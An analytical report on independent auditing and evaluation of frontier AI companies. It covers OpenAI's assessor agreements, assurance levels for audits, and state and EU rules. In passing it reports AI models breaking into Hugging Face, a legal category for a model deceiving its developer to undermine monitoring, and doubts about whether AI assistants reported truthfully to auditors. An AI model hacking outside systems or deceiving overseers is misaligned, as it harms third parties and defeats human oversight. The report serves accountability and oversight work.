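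OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce accepted a similar right for OpenAI to request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and can also say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

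Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is the most damaging restriction for anyone interested in internal deployment. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on a stronger internal one, it could publish only the first finding. METR's pilot in the spring was less restrictive in this respect, because its public report drew conclusions about models that companies were using internally.

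Statements from staff are also harder to publish. Apollo can't report anything it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But when Apollo can't establish what an employee said independently, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can report it.

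Publication may also be delayed. The seven principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay is normal for security flaws, because an attacker could use a published one. It makes less sense for a finding such as poor record-keeping, which nobody outside could exploit.

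Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. Most outside testers cannot expect their evidence to reach people with that power. Disagreements over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

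The committee isn't neutral, though, and no one outside OpenAI and its parent can overrule a redaction. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't also sit on the board of the business. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September.

### How the agreements compare with the pledge

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who made the same comparison more bluntly. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and it seemed to Von Arx that only two of the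 four were allowed to speak to employees. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors and with the questions, particularly since OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz also says that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

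OpenAI defends the arrangement as only a beginning. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use.

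There are good reasons to start with a first phase. Each new person with access to unreleased models is a security risk, and a six-week pilot may reveal practical problems before they matter. Transluce also has an agreed plan for a second assessment, which supports calling this one a first phase. But these reasons do less to justify the gap between the access OpenAI promised and the access it gave. Altman's promise in September was not for a first phase, and by October Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. OpenAI could at least have published a date or a condition for providing the access it had promised.

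The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI had announced access to several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were ongoing.

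The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Chen's word "initial" could mean that OpenAI offered a small part of one model's training as a first step, while Apollo took the announcement to describe what it would get from the beginning. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right until the talks end.

If Meinke's description is the final scope, the assessment would lose most of its value. Apollo might find an incentive for subversion in one part of one model's training, which could be enough to refute the claim that training gave no such incentive. But finding none there wouldn't verify the claim, because the incentive might lie in another part. The part Apollo examined would also show almost nothing about how models behave in internal deployment. Nightingale, in a memo that Faisal quotes, judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes'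 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The episode does show the value of Apollo's right to talk about its limits. Under OpenAI's older contracts, which made even their own terms confidential, the public might have learned about the narrow scope only from a footnote in a system card, or never. Chen's reply also shows a drawback to using this right, since Apollo must keep negotiating with people it has just criticised in public.

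### Three dismissals

OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers by 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, and that the company later defended its decision to fire them.

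Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken the rules and also been right about the company's priorities. Whether the dismissals were fair depends largely on what the researchers shared. Details of an unreleased model's training could help a competitor or a thief, while news of a failed safety test would mostly embarrass OpenAI. A frontier developer has to enforce confidentiality somehow, because some of its secrets could be dangerous if they leaked.

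Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but the worry is reasonable whether or not the dismissals were justified. Other employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs after allegedly talking to a safety organisation. Someone who knows about an unmonitored research tool may now keep quiet about it, even with independent assessors inside the company.

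Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. An employee who wanted to raise a concern about the company with Apollo would therefore risk the company learning of it first.

### Whistleblower policies

OpenAI's whistleblowing policies have improved since 2024. Its old agreements contained clauses that required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted them. Altman said OpenAI removed these clauses in May 2024 so that staff would feel comfortable raising concerns, The Decoder reported that summer. A year later, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Without publication, outsiders can't check whom a policy protects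 or whether it covers reports to anyone outside the company.

But even a good whistleblowing policy may not help an assessor much. Such policies usually cover suspected wrongdoing, which an employee reports to a manager, a hotline or a public authority, and a gap in monitoring often isn't wrongdoing. The engineer who knows about the gap may not think of it as a problem until an evaluator asks the right question. This is why Von Arx values ordinary conversations with staff: "They help you find your blind spots."

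OpenAI could allow those conversations and still protect its secrets. Embedded assessors have already accepted limits on what they may publish, so telling them something doesn't make it public. The company could let any employee speak to them in confidence about the subject of their assessment, and keep its rule that Apollo must confirm what it hears before publishing it. Staff would then be allowed to do something close to what the three researchers allegedly did without permission.

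## The proposal for full audits with levels of assurance

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have different questions, access and terms, so readers can't easily compare how much confidence their findings deserve. Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale in January 2026, months before either company let these evaluators in. It ranges from a level where the auditor mostly takes the company's word to one where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive.

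The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became common. Not every author endorses every claim.

### AVERI

The paper came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that wants every frontier developer to undergo outside audits. Fortune (2026) reported the launch on 15 January. AVERI cofounder Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the institute raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees.

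In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank that drafts standards, builds tools for auditors and promotes policies that would increase demand for them. AVERI doesn't mainly intend to carry out audits itself, and *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that it does not perform them. It did plan some pilot audits with companies, but by early December 2026 no completed pilot was publicly known.

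No single donor provides most of AVERI's money. One donor, AI Underwriting Company, has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so it has a commercial interest in audits becoming more common. Several frontier developers have offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties matter less for a research institute than for an auditor, but AVERI would have to address them if its pilots went ahead.

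### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's own claims and also to judge its practices against its published policies, the law and industry best practice. If auditors checked only the claims, a company could pass by claiming very little, for example that it "thought about safety", which is easy to verify but uninformative.

The audit would cover released products, internal deployment, information security and the way the company makes safety decisions. It would consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, security failures such as the theft of model weights, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It would exclude broad economic effects. It would also largely exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because they raise different problems of access and control.

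An auditor would look for evidence in a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Checking the hardware could reveal unaccounted-for computing power, which may have gone into a model the company hasn't disclosed. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a document is less reliable if its author was under pressure to approve a release.

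Auditing one product at a time can produce a finding that is correct but misleading. An auditor who examined OpenAI's monitor for coding agents in early July 2026 might have correctly found that it worked well without learning that it didn't cover the company's hacking tests. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) also discusses the case for auditing organisations instead of single models.

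### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. In an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level and confidence | Time | Access | Methods | Deception it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its chain of thought; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | None |
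| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of how key systems work inside; samples of logs; records of computing power; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing decisions with policy; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Some selective reporting of good results, but not sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related messages | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen; accounting for computing power | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
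| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus records that reveal tampering, and the hardware itself | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers | Nearly all, even by a determined and well-funded company |

AAL-1 is the highest level that outsiders usually achieved before 2026. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They concede that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. Readers can also learn little from such work about the parts of the company it didn't examine.

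At AAL-2, auditors still use the company's documents but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can find carelessness and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, but they assume that these areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 removes most of that assumption by giving the auditor access to all the company's activities. Deception could still succeed if it compromised the monitoring or involved several parties working together. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to convince even a rival government, but it can't rule out entirely new methods of evasion.

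In January, the authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

### Why the proposal starts with AAL-1 and AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because evaluators can already do it and it gives better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They estimate, very roughly, that it costs $300,000 to $600,000.

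The proposal recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean those that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. The most capable models are the least understood, and their developers have strong incentives to cut corners. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

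The estimates may be too low. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR used about $400,000 in model credits alone to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But a leading developer could afford to pay several times the estimates, which are small compared with what Anthropic plans to invest with Accenture.

AAL-2 is a sensible next step because it is suited to finding mistakes, and the control failures that companies disclosed in 2026 mostly look like mistakes, such as the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests. It can't settle whether a company is honest, though, because auditors assume good faith from the companies people most want to check. They may therefore miss deliberate deception, which would be the most worrying thing to find.

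METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, but it focused on one question. It also did not include the planned check of how Anthropic allocates its computing power, although the proposal lists records of that allocation among the evidence for AAL-2.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that "every critical system is logged" and gives the auditor a list of forty such systems. But one of them stopped keeping logs when engineers moved it to new servers in March, and a research team runs a forty-first critical system that nobody added to the list.

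At AAL-1, the auditor reads the logging policy, interviews the head of security and examines the one system under audit. Unless that system happens to be the faulty one, the auditor can conclude only that the company has a suitable policy and that nothing obvious contradicts the claim.

At AAL-2, the auditor asks for logs from ten of the forty systems. If the ten are chosen at random, the chance of including the faulty one is 25 per cent. Interviews and past incident reports may improve these odds by suggesting where to look. Finding the gap would disprove the claim. If the auditor doesn't find it, the auditor can say that logging worked in the ten systems sampled. The forty-first system will probably stay hidden unless an employee mentions it.

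At AAL-3, the auditor checks all forty systems and compares their combined use of computing power with the company's total. If the forty account for only 94 per cent of it, the company has to explain the rest, which leads the auditor to the forty-first system. Once the company has fixed both problems, the auditor can conclude that all known systems keep logs and that no large system is missing from the list. Continuous monitoring would raise an alert if logging stopped again.

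At AAL-4, the auditor no longer assumes that the logs or the figures for computing power are genuine. Separate teams check the hardware, make unannounced visits and look for signs of tampering. They could then reach a reliable conclusion about a claim even if the company had tried to deceive them, unless it had used a method they did not know about.

At every level, the auditor should also examine how the company defines "critical." A company could make the claim true by leaving its riskiest systems out of the definition. Verification alone wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor would have to judge the definition against good practice.

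### Outside assessment as a complement

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own joint body, sees a more modest role for outsiders. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), it holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal processes but not replace them, and it describes three functions for them.

In a confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may repeat a test, especially if the model scored just below a danger threshold. They may ask whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they may check whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence.

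For robustness, outsiders use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They also supplement the developer's work by providing expertise or staff it lacks, and may design tests for it.

Keeping these functions apart would make companies' lists of outside testers more informative. For example, the advice that some of Meta's testers gave on Muse Spark was mostly supplementation. Such advice may greatly improve the tests without giving the public an independent check on them.

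The Forum's account is realistic about how few qualified assessors exist, and it doesn't require companies to open all their systems. But developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they may look. The Forum expressly sets aside broader auditing to focus on models and their safeguards. An assessor could therefore confirm every result in a system card without learning whether the company logs what its internal agents do.

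### Internal audit

An internal audit team could check those logs year-round. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes a team under a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board, not only to the managers whose work the team checks. The company could staff the team with its own employees, add outside specialists, or hire an outside firm to do all the work.

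The team would work on three levels. Model audits examine capabilities and safeguards such as refusals. System audits examine logging, access and incident response in live operation. Governance audits examine who may approve a release or override a warning. Findings about models go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest, so the board could schedule each type at a different interval. System audits can rely more on ordinary security and IT auditors, who are easier to hire than specialists in frontier AI.

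Internal audit requires sharing fewer secrets outside the company than the Brundage proposal does, and the auditors can return as often as necessary. It would also give a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a source of information other than management. But the public might never see the findings, and an auditor who displeases the company could lose a job or a contract.

Aviation shows how badly self-certification can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues recount that by the time of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure from management. Internal auditors who report to the board are better protected from such pressure, but Brundage and colleagues still consider them too dependent to provide credible assurance alone. Internal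 and external audits work well together, because an outside auditor can start from the internal team's records and test a sample of them.

### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Outside auditors also become dependent on the companies they audit if those companies pay them. The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk, and the consulting also meant that the firm was auditing work it had helped to design.

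Brundage and colleagues would separate auditing from consulting and forbid payment that depends on the result, but they concede that an auditor may still want to be hired again. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Auditors in frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that limit. An auditor that earned equal fees from all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and had no other clients, would get 11 per cent of its fees from each. If its only clients were the four companies that took part in METR's spring pilot, each would provide 25 per cent.

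The money could come instead from a regulator's fund, a levy on the industry, business customers or insurers. The proposal recommends none of these yet, because there is little evidence about which works best, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They would probably care most about harms to customers, which they can price. The authors themselves doubt that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which include much of the risk from misaligned models inside a company. A levy seems better suited to paying for audits of internal controls, because it doesn't require anyone to price the risk of a catastrophe.

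A levy wouldn't by itself stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. The proposal therefore includes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditing after Enron. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. The American body is a useful precedent, but its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail.

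The proposal favors private auditors under public supervision over government auditors, on the grounds that governments struggle to match industry salaries and that private auditing spreads power over AI among more institutions. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than a hundred technical staff, is a partial counterexample to the concern about hiring.

### Whether enough qualified people exist

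The authors estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands.

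No existing evaluator could carry out a full audit of a whole frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the audit and hire specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. They also propose training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and fewer ties to the companies. The history of product testing gives some support for their optimism, since testing laboratories multiplied once manufacturers needed safety certificates, but those laboratories had decades to grow. If demand for AI audits rises much faster than the supply of auditors, many of the audits may be poor.

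Auditors can also use AI to read records that are too long for people. METR did this with about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, some of which ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Hall and Thompson note that METR remained unsure whether its AI assistants had told it the truth. If an audit depends on the same kind of system it is examining, people would need to check a sample of the AI's work.

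### Protecting secrets

Deep access creates a security risk, and an auditor with several clients could carry one company's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use company computers, work on the premises and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Companies already accept similar arrangements with financial auditors and potential buyers. At the higher levels of assurance, cryptography might let a company prove a fact about its data without revealing the data. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested software for this kind of confidential evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

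Krywko's sources worry more about how secrecy and close contact affect auditors. Chiodo says that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls placing auditors alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo's objection goes too far, because some redactions are legitimate. Brundage and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise: the auditor confirms that the public summary is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions. Edwards's warning is harder to answer, because Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all. Rotating the auditors would help, but it would require more of the few who are qualified.

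### What to audit against

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no accepted criteria that are specific enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes AVERI, has published a first standard on matters such as access and independence. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard.

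The gap now matters in practice because Illinois will require large developers to commission annual audits starting in 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The industry group NetChoice objected that such standards don't exist for frontier AI, and that the bill provided no way to develop them or to certify auditors.

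The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* replies that there is time to prepare and that a legal duty will encourage people to write the standards. It adds that the audit is modest because it checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. This answers the practical objection fairly well, but such an audit is only as demanding as the framework. A company could fail if it had promised to log every critical system, but could hardly fail if it had promised only monitoring "as appropriate". The centre therefore also wants developers to publish concrete frameworks.

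Companies may learn to satisfy detailed standards without reducing the risk. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and let auditors change their methods as AI changes. This approach relies heavily on the auditors' judgment, which is another reason to have someone inspect their work.

Even a rigorous audit against good standards may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who formerly led responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The assurance levels measure how reliable a finding is but don't specify what a company must do about it. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers and insurers will favour audited companies, and they want governments to require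 audits before buying AI for health care or defence. This pressure would be weakest for internal deployment, since a model kept for a company's own use has no customers who could refuse to buy it.

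## State laws and the European code of practice

Laws can regulate internal deployment, which is beyond the reach of customer pressure. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover both internal deployment and public release. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet them.

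### Three laws from one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

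All three laws use the same template (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and much of their wording is identical. They apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents.

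| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with updates the regulator agrees to |
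| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses their role | Developer discloses their role | Developer discloses their role and commissions an annual audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

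The computing threshold is easy to apply but may become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, some of the most advanced models could fall below it. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue. But the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework, so a previously voluntary promise now has some legal force. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as the main point of SB 53.

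### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

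SB 53 lists the topics developers must address without setting standards they must meet. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, which it can do in the system card. The law seems to allow a developer to report that no outside evaluators took part.

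New York's requirements may become stricter. The amended bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". It also lets the new office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could probably use these powers to get more information about a developer's controls, but not to require a particular control.

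All three laws still allow developers to weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause.

### Internal use and whistleblowers

Each state requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of this risk. This improves on voluntary disclosure because a public body will learn something about models that perhaps no outsider has tested.

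But the public won't see the summaries, which are exempt from public records laws. Developers must publish a report only when they make a new model available to others, so their staff can start using it before any report is due. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Since summaries are due every three months, a model like that could be public before the state learns about its internal use.

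California and Illinois also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but New York's final version has no such provision. California's protection covers staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The list doesn't include outside safety organisations, so the provision probably wouldn't have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, if they did what the company alleges. It doesn't include embedded evaluators either. Adding them would be a small change and would help staff who may be afraid to talk to them.

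### Which incidents developers must report

All three laws require a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

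California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't delay its report by continuing to investigate. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

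SB 53's definition is too narrow for most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the case. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in the article that settling for a narrower law was a mistake. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't count unless someone dies or is injured, although the damage might not appear for months.

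Newsom has since moved back towards the stricter approach. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans in response to the incidents, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Mandatory standards would change the law more than a shorter reporting deadline, because SB 53 lets each developer set its own standards.

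### The annual audit in Illinois

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Earlier proposals in California included one, but the final law did not, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

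The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, if a company with $2 billion in annual revenue started training its first model above the computing threshold on 1 November 2027, it would qualify that day, and the duty would begin 90 days later, on 30 January 2028. If it started on 1 September 2027, the 90 days would end in November, so the duty would begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit.

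Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large commercial partnership, like the one between Accenture and Anthropic, would count. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from hiring the same auditor every year or buying consulting from it. Brundage and colleagues favor separating auditing from consulting for this reason.

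The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It can restrict how the auditor handles this material, for example by banning copies, limiting notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on the premises. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to models, though an auditor could hardly assess a company's controls without talking to the people who run them.

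In the report, the auditor must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

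The state has no clear right to see the full report. If officials ask for access, the Act allows the developer to give them a redacted version. However, another provision exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that legislators thought the state might sometimes have one. The lack of a clear right is a serious weakness, because officials can't easily tell whether a developer has redacted too much without seeing the full report. Trade secrets are a reason to keep a report from competitors, but not from a regulator that already has a duty to protect confidential reports.

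The fine may also be too low to ensure audits happen. A developer that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million, about the same as Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for the cost of an AAL-2 audit, which would give moderate confidence. Most companies will probably comply anyway, because skipping the audit would be embarrassing and the maximum fine triples for later violations. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

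### What an audit proves if the framework is weak

The auditor checks whether a developer has met the Act's requirements for frameworks, reports and truthful statements. The developer writes its own framework, and a vague one makes the audit easier to pass. The audit doesn't directly cover the developer's separate duty to report incidents to the state.

Suppose one developer promises to monitor its internal agents "where appropriate". It monitors 60 per cent of their sessions and has a written reason for leaving out the rest, so its auditor concludes that it complied. A second developer promises to monitor every session and manages 98 per cent. Its auditor has to consider whether the missing 2 per cent is a material deviation. The second developer has the better control but might get the worse report, so anyone comparing the reports would also need to compare the frameworks.

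The penalties also discourage precise promises, which are easier to break, because breaking one can cost $1 million. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to replace "every session" with "where appropriate" before the first audit. The Act would require the developer to publish a justification for the change, but it doesn't require the justification to be sound.

An audit of a weak framework could still show whether the company's public statements were true and whether anyone had the authority to enforce its rules. The required assessment of internal controls would also let a conscientious auditor describe poor monitoring even if the company had broken no promise. But a finding of compliance would not show that the controls were adequate. To establish that, Illinois would need to set minimum standards or require auditors to judge the framework against good practice.

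### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, as the chapter's chairs stress in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet these duties and show that it complies in some other way.

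The code goes further than the state laws on external testing. Its Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes one for developers that can show their model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code, and one for developers that cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Developers must give evaluators adequate access to the model, along with the information and time to test it properly.

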